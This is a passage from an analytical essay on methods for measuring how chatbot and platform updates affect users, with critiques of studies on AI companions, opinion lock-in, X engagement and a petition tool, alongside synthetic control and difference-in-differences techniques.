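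Among the amplifying factors, signs of vulnerability showed the most striking increase. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened because people's lives became harder, since there is no reason to expect hardship to follow a clear trend over a year. The remaining explanations are that users became more open or that different users began leaving ratings, and the transcripts would look the same in both cases.

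The gradual onset is evidence against the new models being the cause if the influence lies in the replies themselves, because a model that flatters people more should do so from its first day. It is much weaker evidence if the influence depends on people growing attached to a chatbot or relying on it, since that effect would build up over months, much as the recorded one did.

The possible causes may also have reinforced one another. A new model can change who uses Claude, who leaves ratings and how freely people talk. People who have used Claude for longer may ask it for more personal advice regardless of which model answers. One series of monthly rates can't separate these effects.

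A similar slow rise appears in public discussion of ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise around the time OpenAI released GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024.

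Dai and colleagues dated these changes by fitting each topic's share with a series of straight lines whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data and kept a date if at least half of the fits selected it. Both topics had a turning point at GPT-4o's release, but this procedure could only choose between release dates. The releases came about once every three months, so a turn with an unrelated cause would probably fall near one of them. Dai and colleagues also smoothed the data with a thirty-day average, which blurs the timing further.

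Other changes to ChatGPT make the attribution to GPT-4o less certain. OpenAI had introduced a memory feature in April 2024, and posts about whether ChatGPT was conscious began to rise when a new voice mode was released at the end of July. Dai and colleagues say they are not drawing a formal causal conclusion. They also make the strong assumption that a topic's share would have stayed roughly constant if nothing had affected it. Reddit posts show what people consider worth posting about, which can change even if their use of ChatGPT doesn't.

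### Bends in the trend

If influence accumulates slowly, an update might change the slope of a trend in user behaviour. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in WildChat. They worried about a feedback loop in which a chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them, users take this as independent confirmation, and the next version learns from users who have become more confident in those opinions.

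Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. Everyone counts some evidence twice, because nobody allows for the fact that the AI's opinion partly came from them. The group becomes confident of a false belief whenever

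(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for the population to become stuck. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that factors such as people's attempts to check facts counteract this, so the model shows how a population could become stuck, but not that any real one has.

A population heading for this state should talk about a narrowing range of ideas, and this is something logs can measure. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. They arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters towards the root, and concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To score the diversity of a set of messages, they considered pairs of concepts drawn at random from it and found the smallest cluster containing both. If n is the number of concepts in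 the whole tree and m is the number in that cluster, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of n/m) / log n

The score is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if every pair is unrelated, meaning that the smallest cluster containing both concepts is the whole tree.

Repetition can lower this score a great deal. Suppose a tree has a million concepts, any two different concepts are unrelated, and one concept makes up 1% of all mentions. About one pair in 10,000 will be that concept twice, which raises the average of n/m from 1 to about 101 and lowers the diversity score from 1 to 0.67. A war or an election that many people asked about could therefore substantially lower the diversity score of political conversation, even if the chatbot hadn't narrowed anyone's views.

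Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to link diversity to updates. Economists usually apply this design to rules such as an unemployment benefit that rises with a person's previous wage up to a cap. If the relationship between previous wage and time taken to find work also changes slope at the cap, the benefit is a plausible cause. When the design is applied to a date, the analyst tests whether the trend changes slope there (k in the RDiT equation), not whether it jumps (J). The design suits slow influence reasonably well, because a user's total exposure to a new version is zero until the switch and grows steadily after it.

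WildChat had enough data around three version switches. The table gives the results for concepts related to morality, politics and religion.

| Question | Conversations examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did diversity fall over the year? | GPT-4 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | No, it rose (p < 0.05) |
| Did the trend turn downwards at the switch? | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | Yes (p < 0.05) |
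| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| | GPT-4, January 2024 version | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Were individual users' messages less diverse after more switches? | Most active 1% of users | Probably (p = 0.07) |

The opposite trends for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are hard to reconcile with the idea that talking to chatbots narrows people's concerns. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this wouldn't explain the large difference in moral and political topics. The downward turns are more consistent, though less so when the researchers measured diversity in other ways. At the June 2023 switch, the trend turned significantly downwards on all six of their measures. At the January 2024 switch of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it did so on only two, and it turned upwards on one of the others.

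Qiu and colleagues argue that a sudden bend points to the update because confounders "almost always change smoothly". A kink design needs a stronger version of this premise than RDiT, which requires only that nothing else jumps on the update date. A kink design also requires that nothing else starts to speed up or slow down then. Such changes are common, and they can bend a trend without producing a jump. For example, many schools and universities finish for the summer in June, and as students leave over the following weeks, fewer people ask for help with essays on ethics or politics. Interest in a news story can also grow day by day after it breaks.

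Confounders that change smoothly can still produce an apparent kink if the analyst assumes the wrong shape for the trend. Suppose diversity, on a scale of 0 to 100, is falling, and its rate of decline grows by 0.001 points a day each day. If an analyst fits one straight line to the sixty days before a date and another to the sixty days after, the second line will be steeper by 0.06 points a day, whichever date the analyst picks. Qiu and colleagues fitted polynomials, which can follow a curve, but Hausman and Rapson's ozone simulations showed that a flexible polynomial may also bend to fit events far from the date. The best way to find out how much this matters would be to look for kinks on many dates when no version changed.

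Publicity is a less likely explanation for shifts in the WildChat data than for shifts around a typical release. Qiu and colleagues used the dates on which the WildChat site itself switched versions. These were usually later than OpenAI's releases, so much of the publicity had passed by the time the site's users got the new version. The switches also didn't coincide with other companies' launches. However, the site's owners could have changed something else on the same day.

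To rule out the possibility that different people had arrived, Qiu and colleagues analysed individual users. They tested whether a person's messages became less diverse as the number of past switches increased, allowing for the date, the person's language and several other factors. Estimated diversity fell on all six measures, significantly on two. This is useful evidence against turnover of users, but it doesn't confirm the kinks. The count of past switches rises in steps, so its coefficient measures a lasting drop after each switch rather than a change in slope. The count also increases over time, so it can absorb any nonlinear part of a long-run trend.

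Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. The results give some reason to think that conversations on WildChat changed around the switches, but much less reason to think that a feedback loop caused the change, because a new version could narrow conversations in other ways. For instance, if it refused more political questions, users might stop asking them, even if the model had learned nothing from its users' opinions.

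### A break on a crowded day

A sudden change is easier to date than a gradual one, but it can still be hard to explain. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined engagement with Elon Musk's posts on X, the social network he owns, from 1 January to 25 October 2024, and found that it rose abruptly in mid-July. They compared Musk's account with other prominent political accounts, including those of the right-wing commentators Jack Posobiec and Tucker Carlson and, on the left, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

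| | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 2.38 / 1.57 = 1.52, or 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 3.38 / 2.52 = 1.34, or 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 2.86 / 2.30 = 1.24, or 24% |

Graham and Andrejevic had to infer an update from the behaviour it might have caused, whereas in the chatbot studies everyone knew that an update had taken place. X restricts researchers' access to its data, and the company didn't reply to a request for comment before they published. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers work on boosting his posts in 2023, after one of his posts did worse than a similar one by President Biden. That makes a second intervention more plausible, but it isn't evidence that one happened in July 2024.

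The comparison accounts help rule out anything that would have affected all political accounts in roughly the same proportion. If X had started counting views more generously, or if the approaching election had made the whole site busier, the other accounts should have gained about as much as Musk. They did gain a lot, so Musk's 138% gain alone would greatly overstate any special treatment.

Comparing Musk's account with others can't rule out causes that affected only Musk. The break falls on 13 July, when a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Musk later gave more than $100 million to a group supporting Trump's campaign. People had a new reason to read and share his posts, and he had a new reason to write about politics. None of the comparison accounts went through the same change. Graham and Andrejevic also found that conservative accounts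 had become more visible than progressive ones since July, but the attempt on Trump's life could easily have caused that without an algorithm favouring them.

The comparison could also understate a boost. Harris became the Democratic candidate after Biden withdrew on 21 July, and interest in her would have raised the comparison group's figures. Changes to the platform may also have raised them, since the abstract of the researchers' report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, suggests that such changes affected every account examined. If so, Musk's gain relative to the other accounts leaves out any part of the boost that they shared.

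Which metric shows Musk's largest advantage also depends on whether one subtracts or divides the growth rates. Graham and Andrejevic describe his advantage as particularly large for retweets and likes. Subtraction gives retweets the largest gap, at 86 percentage points, compared with 81 for views and 56 for likes, while division, used in the table, puts views well ahead. Division is the better choice if Musk's engagement would otherwise have grown in the same proportion as everyone else's, but nobody can observe whether it would have.

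The figures also provide weak evidence for a boost. Dividing the growth in likes by the growth in views suggests that likes per view rose by about 46% for the comparison accounts and by only about 20% for Musk. X may have been showing his posts to more people who had little interest in them. But someone who has just become important news also attracts curious readers who don't press "like". His posts about rockets might offer a better test, because a boost to his whole account would raise views of those posts too, whereas a political endorsement gives people less reason to read about a launch.

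View counts mainly measure what X showed people. Even proof of a boost would not show whether the extra posts changed anyone's opinions. Researchers could investigate that by randomly assigning users to different feeds, as one team has done on X.

### Updates that people noticed

The reaction to the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 was much less ambiguous. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with little warning, which upset many people who had grown fond of it. According to Dai and colleagues, people wrote about 700 posts a day on r/ChatGPT in the following week, up from the usual 125. More than a quarter of these posts were complaints about the new version, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations.

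At least 30.5% of the complaints involved emotional support or attachment. Dai and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's estimate that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since people are more likely to post about things that upset them, but the size of the gap suggests that a use that is rare in the logs can matter a great deal to the people involved. Over the three years, 6.6% of posts about companionship mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 3.0% of all posts, which suggests that people who are attached to a chatbot notice when its personality changes.

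These complaints are good evidence of cause because people explained in them what they were angry about. A log of clicks would show only that activity had jumped in a busy week.

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people who regard a chatbot as a partner or close companion. They collected 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. They scored the tone of each day's posts with a list that rates words for pleasantness and for a sense of control, then used an interrupted time series to compare trends before and after GPT-5's release. Pleasantness had been rising by 0.00017 a day and then fell by 0.00033 a day, with little immediate change at the release. After 100 days, that decline would put it 0.05 below the old trend on a scale of 0 to 1. The sense of control went from rising slightly to declining.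 Posts about changes to models jumped at the release, and posts sharing pictures or creative prompts dropped.

Lee and colleagues reason that since the release clearly changed what people discussed, it probably caused the shifts in the other series as well. This inference is premature because the slopes after August also reflect later events. For example, OpenAI began to redirect some conversations to stricter models, and people complained about that too.

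The way Lee and colleagues collected posts could also have produced part of the decline. Reddit limits each query to 1,000 posts, so between October and December 2025 they took the highest-scoring and newest posts, then added others by following individual users. Posts from the spring were therefore more likely to be included because they were popular, while posts from the autumn could be included because they were recent. If popular posts tend to be happier, the sampled posts would become less happy over time even if the forum's mood stayed the same.

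The interviews and survey are more informative about the cause. People described companions that seemed "censored" or "lobotomized" after the change, and connected this with the new model and its safety restrictions. Not everyone minded, and one was pleased that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Many tried to restore the old personality by rewriting their instructions, keeping written records of the relationship or moving the companion to another company's model. Lee and colleagues also point to earlier research on updates to two companion apps, Replika and Soulmate, that caused users serious emotional harm. Their own participants, however, were a small and unusual group. They recruited mostly from companion communities, where people had already discussed the update at length, and kept only 43 of 502 survey responses after removing spam and poor answers.

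This reaction was almost the opposite of a response to covert influence, because people knew what had changed and roughly when, resented it, and tried to undo it. If GPT-5 had kept the personality they loved but slightly nudged their political opinions, they might not have noticed anything to complain about.

The attachment people formed before August 2025 is closer to covert influence, although they knew they were attached. None of the thirteen interviewees had set out to start a romantic relationship with an AI, and only 23% of the survey's respondents had intended to. The relationships usually developed out of work, creative writing or curiosity. Some people said the chatbot had taken the initiative, for instance by suddenly calling them its wife or husband. One person said they had left their religion partly because of their companion's influence.

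Changes like these happen on different days for different people, so they don't produce a jump at the release date. The rise in posts about therapy after GPT-4o's release, for example, took much longer to stand out in the forum data than complaints about GPT-5, which filled r/ChatGPT within a week. When Dai and colleagues ran their monitoring system on the old posts as if they were arriving day by day, it raised its first alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, more than five months after GPT-4o's release.

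## What can replace a control group when everyone gets the update?

Graham and Andrejevic compared Elon Musk's posts with those of other political accounts, which removed any change that affected all of them equally. An analyst could do the same for an AI update by comparing updated users with people who didn't have the update during the same weeks. A good comparison group has the same trend and season (S) as the updated users, goes through the same events (E) and has its behaviour measured in the same way (M). Subtracting the comparison group's change from the updated users' change should then leave approximately the update's effect. Such a group is hard to find when a company gives the update to everyone within days.

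### Mixing a comparison group from donors

Synthetic control builds a comparison group by averaging several unaffected units. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) used it to estimate how much California's Proposition 99 had reduced smoking. From January 1989, the law raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The rest of the country was a poor comparison because Californians already smoked less and their smoking was falling faster.

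The analyst starts with a donor pool, the set of units that could go into the average. Abadie and colleagues took the other 49 states and dropped eleven that had launched large anti-smoking programmes or raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, because those states couldn't show what happens without such a policy.

The next step is to give each donor a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the synthetic unit is always an average of real ones. Within those limits, the analyst picks the weights that make the average match the affected unit as closely as possible before the event. If Y₁ₜ is the affected unit's outcome in month t, Yⱼₜ is donor j's and wⱼ is donor j's weight, the simplest version minimises

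sum over the months before the event of (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

Abadie and colleagues also matched on other predictors of smoking, such as cigarette prices and beer consumption. Only Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah received any weight. In 1988 the 38 donor states averaged 114.2 packs per person, while synthetic California's figure was 91.6, close to the real state's 90.1.

The weights stay fixed after the event, and the estimated effect in month t is Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ, the gap between the treated unit's outcome and the weighted average of the comparison units. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in synthetic California, the weighted average of other states.

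Matching past outcomes is useful only if it helps predict what would have happened later without the change. Abadie and colleagues show that it does if the outcome depends on influences that all the units share but respond to differently. A mix of states that has tracked California through nineteen years of changing prices and fashions probably responds to these influences as California does, even the ones nobody measured. If the matching period is short, the weights can fit random noise instead.

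### An example with three donors

Suppose a company updates its chatbot in one country at the start of month four, while three other countries keep the old version. The invented figures below show the percentage of chats that a classifier flags as worrying.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated country | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Donor A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
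| Donor B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Donor C | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Half A, half B | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Simple average of A, B and C | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

An equal mix of A and B, with no weight on C, matches the updated country's first three months exactly. In the fourth month the mix is at 3.8% and the updated country is at 4.3%, so the estimated effect is 0.5 points. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given 1.1 points, because the updated country averaged 3.2% over the first three months.

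To judge whether 0.5 points is more than chance, the analyst repeats the procedure on each donor, as if that donor had received the update. These placebo tests are across places, while the earlier ones were across dates. If the real gap is among the largest, chance is a less likely explanation. But a donor can also show a large gap because the others match it poorly. Donor A had the lowest rate in every month, so no average of B and C can match it. The best match is B alone, which leaves a gap of 2.4 points in month 4, almost five times the gap for the updated country. Most of that gap was there before the update, when it averaged 2.0 points. For this reason, *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) ranks units by the typical size of the gap after the event divided by its typical size before. For donor A, this ratio is only 1.2.

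A study with only three donors can't produce a p-value below 1/4, even if the updated country ranks first, because a country picked at random from the four would do so a quarter of the time. A p-value of 5% requires at least 19 donors. With 38 donors, as in the smoking study, the smallest possible p-value is 1/39, or about 2.6%. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviewed 31 applications of synthetic control and found that small datasets were very common, so this problem isn't specific to AI.

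Sometimes no mix of donors matches the updated country. If that country had started at 7%, above every donor, no average of them could have reached it. *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018) notes that a near-perfect match becomes harder to find as the number of things to match increases. Abadie and colleagues advise against using synthetic control when the fit is poor. That advice is easy to follow honestly, because the analyst can choose the weights and check the fit before seeing any data from after the event.

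### Two alternatives to synthetic control

Difference-in-differences is older and simpler. The analyst takes the change in the updated group and subtracts the change in the comparison group:

effect = (updated after − updated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the update, the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. This assumption is called parallel trends. In the example, the simple average of the three donors fell by about 0.07 points, so difference-in-differences gives 1.1 + 0.07, or about 1.2 points. That is more than twice the synthetic control's estimate and slightly worse than ignoring the donors, because donor C's rate was falling while the updated country's was rising. *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies* (2023) describes synthetic control as a modification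 of difference-in-differences for such cases, on the grounds that a weighted average of some donors may represent the missing counterfactual better than an equal average of all of them.

Google researchers proposed another approach, with software called CausalImpact that many companies now use. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, objected that ordinary difference-in-differences ignores serial correlation and usually compares only two points in time, so it can't show how an effect grows or fades. Their model divides the outcome into parts:

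outcome = trend + season + Σⱼ βⱼ × (control series j) + noise

The trend's level and slope can drift a little each day, and the model estimates how much they usually drift from the data before the event. It then forecasts the period after the event, using the control series' observed values from that period, and treats the difference between the observed outcome and the forecast as the effect. The coefficients βⱼ can be negative and don't have to add up to one. To avoid picking up accidental correlations from a long list of candidate controls, the model initially assumes that many of them are useless and averages its forecasts over different selections.

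The forecast's uncertainty interval widens as it moves further from the event. In a simulated example by Brodersen and colleagues, the cumulative effect of a real intervention was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about five months, because the uncertainty had accumulated. Slow influence is hard to detect this way, since its effect may be largest when the forecast is least certain.

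An analyst can run CausalImpact without a control series, and the output will look the same, but the model then has only the earlier trend and seasonal pattern to go on. This makes it an interrupted time series analysis with a more careful account of uncertainty, and its estimate will include the effect of any marketing campaign that starts on the launch date. Abadie (2021) similarly warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that applications of his own method can produce misleading estimates if they ignore the context.

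### Why a worldwide release leaves no good donors

All of these methods need units that the event did not affect. If a company updates its chatbot everywhere in the same week, no country can serve as a donor. The obvious substitutes are other companies' chatbots, but these have their own problems, even if a rival agreed to share its logs.

Rival chatbots make their own changes. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for judging studies, includes a check on whether researchers removed donors that went through similar policies or shocks at the same time. Abadie and colleagues excluded eleven states with a test of this kind covering twelve years. Because chatbots change every few weeks, the same test might exclude every rival. A rival might also copy whatever made the update popular. If both chatbots become more flattering and both sets of users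 respond, the gap between them stays small and the analyst concludes that little happened.

Users also move between services, which breaks the assumption that the update affects only the updated unit. Suppose two chatbots each have a million chats a month, of which 3% are flagged. One company gives its chatbot a warmer voice, and some troubled users switch to it, bringing 2,000 flagged chats with them. The flagged rate rises to 3.19% on the updated chatbot and falls to 2.81% on its rival. The difference-in-differences estimate is then 0.39 points, even though the users who switched are having the same conversations as before. A before-and-after comparison of the updated chatbot alone would be off by only 0.19 points. Using the rival as a control doubles the error because each flagged chat that moves raises one service's rate and lowers the other's.

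Spillover can also work in the opposite direction. Brodersen and colleagues give the example of an American advertising campaign that also reaches people in Canada. The campaign raises Canadian sales too, so an analyst who uses Canada as the control underestimates its effect. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* allows the use of control units that the event may have affected, by estimating the effects on them as well. But its placebo test still compares these units with unaffected ones, and there may be none after a worldwide release.

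### The eleven weeks when Australia had to wait

Companies sometimes release an update to some users later than others. They may start with a few countries, hold a feature back where the law is unclear, or let users decide when to upgrade. Users who don't have the update yet can serve as a temporary comparison group, but the quality of the comparison depends largely on the reason for the delay.

In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) studied a delay of this kind at Change.org, a petition website. In 2023 the site added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. It ran A/B tests of the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada from April, released it fully there at the start of October, and released it in Australia in late December. Two employees told the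 researchers that the delay was due to internal logistics. This supports using Australia as a control group, since it suggests that nobody held the tool back because of how Australian petitions were doing.

The researchers collected 1.5 million public petitions and used about 280,000 of them in the main comparison, from the 65 weeks before the A/B tests and the eleven weeks from 2 October to 15 December 2023, when Australia was the only one of these four countries without the tool. They left out the six months of testing because they couldn't tell which users had access. The next table gives their difference-in-differences estimates, with confidence intervals that allow for errors lasting from week to week within a country.

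| | Before the tool | Effect of access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.6 words | 39.0 to 68.2 |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Variety of vocabulary (0 to 1) | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −8.3 to 3.3 |
| Petitions with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | −11.6 to 1.0 |

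Petitions also became more alike, with their average similarity, measured by comparing numerical representations of the texts, rising by 0.056 from a base of 0.240. Student raters found a sample of petitions from after the launch better written and more persuasive than earlier ones, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, though this comparison had no control group. Yet the petitions attracted no more support, and perhaps less. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked local knowledge, readers may have suspected AI, or writers may have felt less attached to a text they hadn't written and so shared it less.

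The control group made a large difference to the estimate for length. Across all four countries, the median petition grew by 91 words, from 110 before the tests to 201 after the launch, but the difference-in-differences estimate of the tool's effect is only 54 words. The two figures use slightly different averages, but most of the gap is probably because Australian petitions got longer too. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and by mid-December 2023 the researchers' classifier labelled 28% of Australian petitions as AI-written, compared with 68% where the tool was available. So the study measures the effect of adding the tool when ChatGPT already existed, which is smaller than the effect of AI writing as a whole.

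Australia later provided a kind of replication. In the first three countries, the share of petition titles containing the word "implement" rose from under 1% to between 4% and 5%, with a sharp jump in October. In Australia the rise came around December, when Australians got the tool. Any other cause would have had to affect the first three countries in October and Australia in December, which makes this pattern more convincing than any p-value in the study.

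The findings about comments and signatures are less secure. A single control country can't show whether something unusual happened there. For example, Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, and if it made Australians more eager to sign petitions, the other countries would appear to have done worse. That might explain a few percentage points of support, but it could hardly add 54 words to the median petition elsewhere. The drop in signatures was statistically significant when the researchers grouped errors by month, but not when they grouped them by country, as in the table. They consider four countries too few for grouping by country to be reliable.

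They also built synthetic controls from Australia, New Zealand and India, which all had to wait for the tool, and found effects in the same direction and of similar size. This helps a little because synthetic controls don't require parallel trends. But with three donors, the lowest p-value the placebo ranking could give was 0.25. For the number of people writing petitions, where trends had differed between countries, they used the Brodersen model with the same three donors and found no clear change.

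To check whether the tool had brought in different people, Corpus and colleagues looked at 4,611 users who wrote at least two petitions. Those who gained access between their first and second petitions wrote 39% more the second time, compared with about 6% for those who never had access and 7% for those who had it both times. This is good evidence that the same people changed what they published. The evidence that access changed how well their petitions did is weaker. Second petitions did worse than first ones in every group, as one would expect if people with a successful first petition were more likely to return. The decline was statistically significant for users who gained access and not for those who never had it, but the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

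### What RDiT added to the petition study

The researchers had also planned an RDiT analysis. They placed the cutoff at the start of the A/B tests in April, because a cutoff in October would have meant comparing periods six months apart. They looked for a change in slope because they expected the tool to reach more users as the tests went on.

RDiT and difference-in-differences both show the same direction of change in the texts. The trends in length, reading level and vocabulary turned upwards much more in the three countries with the tests than in Australia. But RDiT doesn't provide an independent estimate of the size of the change, because it covers the months of testing, when Change.org was still experimenting with the instructions it gave the model.

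Difference-in-differences found no improvement in comments or signatures after the full launch, but an analyst using RDiT alone, with no control group, might have concluded that the tool was beginning to help. From April, the trend in these outcomes turned slightly upwards in the three countries with the tests. It also turned upwards in Australia, where nobody had the tool, so the AI probably didn't cause the improvement.

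### When users choose their own moment

Many apps offer a new version and let users install it when they like. At any time, some people are still using the old one, and it's tempting to treat them as a control group. von Brzeski, Taddy and Draper (2015), in *Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies*, show how misleading this can be. They followed 10.5 million eBay users for a year, during which the company released seven new versions of one product. (The paper keeps the product secret, along with the exact measure of user activity.)

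The people who upgraded in the first week were the most active users, and average activity fell as others upgraded. Suppose keen users take ten actions a week on the site and everyone else takes two. If only the keen users have upgraded, the new version's users average ten actions and the old version's average two, even if the versions are identical. Von Brzeski and colleagues call this the early-adopter effect.

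The eBay study reports results as a ratio, dividing the activity that upgraders would have had without the new features by the activity they actually had. A ratio of 1 means the release made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it increased activity. The counterfactual is an imagined placebo, in which eBay releases the old version again under a new number. This idea is also useful for chatbots, because it separates the effect of a new model from the excitement of getting one.

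A simple comparison divided upgraders' average activity in the six weeks before each release by their average in the six weeks after, giving 0.82 for version 9 and 0.72 for version 10. Taken literally, the second figure means that version 10 raised activity by 39% (1/0.72 = 1.39). Nobody at eBay would have believed this, because earlier releases had not dramatically changed related measures.

The researchers then added variables for how many weeks after a release each user upgraded. This failed with only one release in the data. The estimate for version 9 was 0.88, 1.19 or 1.35, depending on how many weeks of data they included, so the release could appear either very good or very bad for activity. The estimates varied because, within one release, the variables for having version 9 and for upgrade timing describe almost the same people at the same times. Their correlation was 0.984, too high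 for a regression to separate their effects.

Analysing all the releases together solved this, because different people upgraded early each time. The correlation dropped to 0.216, and the model could estimate how early adopters usually behave and subtract that. The ratio became 1.004 for version 9, suggesting almost no effect, and 1.028 for version 10, suggesting a slight reduction in activity.

These results are plausible, but eBay had no experiment to check them against. The researchers rejected several models partly because the answers seemed unbelievable, and stopped when the answers were close to what the company's experts expected. If version 9 had been a great success, they might have rejected a correct result for the same reason. They tested the model on users whose data it hadn't seen, but a model can accurately predict what people did and still be wrong about what they would have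 done with a different version.

A chatbot company that lets users pick a model from a menu could use this approach if early adopters behave much the same at each release. That condition may fail for the updates that matter most to studies of influence. People attached to a particular chatbot might rush to install one update and avoid the next because they have heard that it changes the chatbot's personality.

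### Comparing users by their earlier tasks

When everyone gets the update on the same day and nobody can refuse it, people still differ in how much it affects them. An update might improve a chatbot's coding a lot and its fiction only a little. A programmer would then experience a bigger change than a novelist, even though both have the same version and lived through the same season and launch. Tribbia, who works at Google, uses these differences in place of an untreated group to estimate how a model's quality affects engagement.

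Each user gets an exposure score, which is the average quality of the model on the tasks that user brings to it:

Qᵢₜ = Σ_c w_ic × q_c,v(t)

Here w_ic is the share of user i's activity in task category c, and q_c,v(t) is the quality rating, in that category, of the version in use in week t. Tribbia then subtracts the average exposure of everyone using the same version and includes a separate term for each version in the regression. That term absorbs anything that affects all users of the version equally, such as general publicity.

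The weights come from an early period, the first seven weeks in Tribbia's test, and then stay fixed. If they changed with current use, people who took up coding because the new model was good at it would get higher exposure as a result of the update, and the calculation would confuse cause and effect.

Economists call this a shift-share design because it combines a shift that is the same for everyone (the change in quality for each task) with shares that differ between people (the task mix). They have long used it to study, for example, how an industry's decline affects towns that relied on it to different degrees. Tribbia's version assumes that, among users with the same subscription type and earlier level of engagement, task mix is unrelated to how engagement would have changed without the update.

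Tribbia tested the estimator on simulated logs of 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with three versions of the model and a known effect of quality on how many days users were active. The estimates below show how much of that effect each method recovered.

| Method | Share of the true effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Within-version estimator, frozen weights | 81–88% |
| Change in each user compared with others (difference-in-differences) | 78% |
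| Each user compared with their own average | 69% |
| No terms for the version | 63% |
| Weights that follow current use | 62% |

The estimator falls short mainly because a few weeks of activity give only a rough picture of what someone uses a chatbot for. With three weeks of history instead of seven, it recovered 78% of the true effect. Tribbia corrects for this by dividing the estimate by 0.861, a measure of how stable people's task mixes are, which brings the seven-week estimate to 102% of the true effect. But the correction can also make estimates worse. It moved the estimate for session length from 99% of the true effect to 115%, and the estimate for the risk of users leaving from 136% to 158%. A company working with real logs wouldn't know the true effect, so it couldn't tell from the results whether the correction had helped.

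### What the simulation leaves open

Nobody has yet tested the estimator on real logs. Tribbia's simulated users satisfy its main assumption by design. Real programmers might be using chatbots more every month for reasons unrelated to any update, such as their employers' policies, and the estimator would count this growth as an effect of better coding. Publicity can cause the same problem. A term for each version removes the effect of advertising that reaches everyone equally, but companies tend to advertise whatever has improved most. If the launch campaign focuses on coding, programmers get both the largest improvement and the most encouragement to use it.

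Tribbia ran two checks. The first shuffled the exposure scores among users, and the effect disappeared, as it should. This shows that the method doesn't find effects in pure noise, but it can't reveal bias from links between task mix and other causes of engagement, because shuffling destroys those links too. The second, a lead test, replaced the current version's quality ratings with those of the next version. The next version shouldn't have affected users, who hadn't seen it yet, but the test found a clear effect and so failed. Tribbia attributes the failure to the simulation, in which every task improves with every version, so that current and future exposure have a correlation of 0.97. The test would be more likely to work with real updates that make some tasks worse.

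The high correlation also suggests that the estimator may not be measuring the update at all. In the simulation, the rating for coding rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and the rating for creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. A user who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on writing goes from an exposure of 3.36 to 4.28, while someone with the opposite mix goes from 2.93 to 3.90. The gap between them is 0.43 at the start and 0.38 at the end, almost entirely because the model was always better at coding. The estimate then depends mostly on programmers being more active than writers, which could have many causes, and hardly at all on who gained more from the new version. Tribbia notes that the method still works if an update improves every task by the same amount. This is a drawback for detecting a particular update's influence, because the method would give an answer even when no user had gained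 more than any other.

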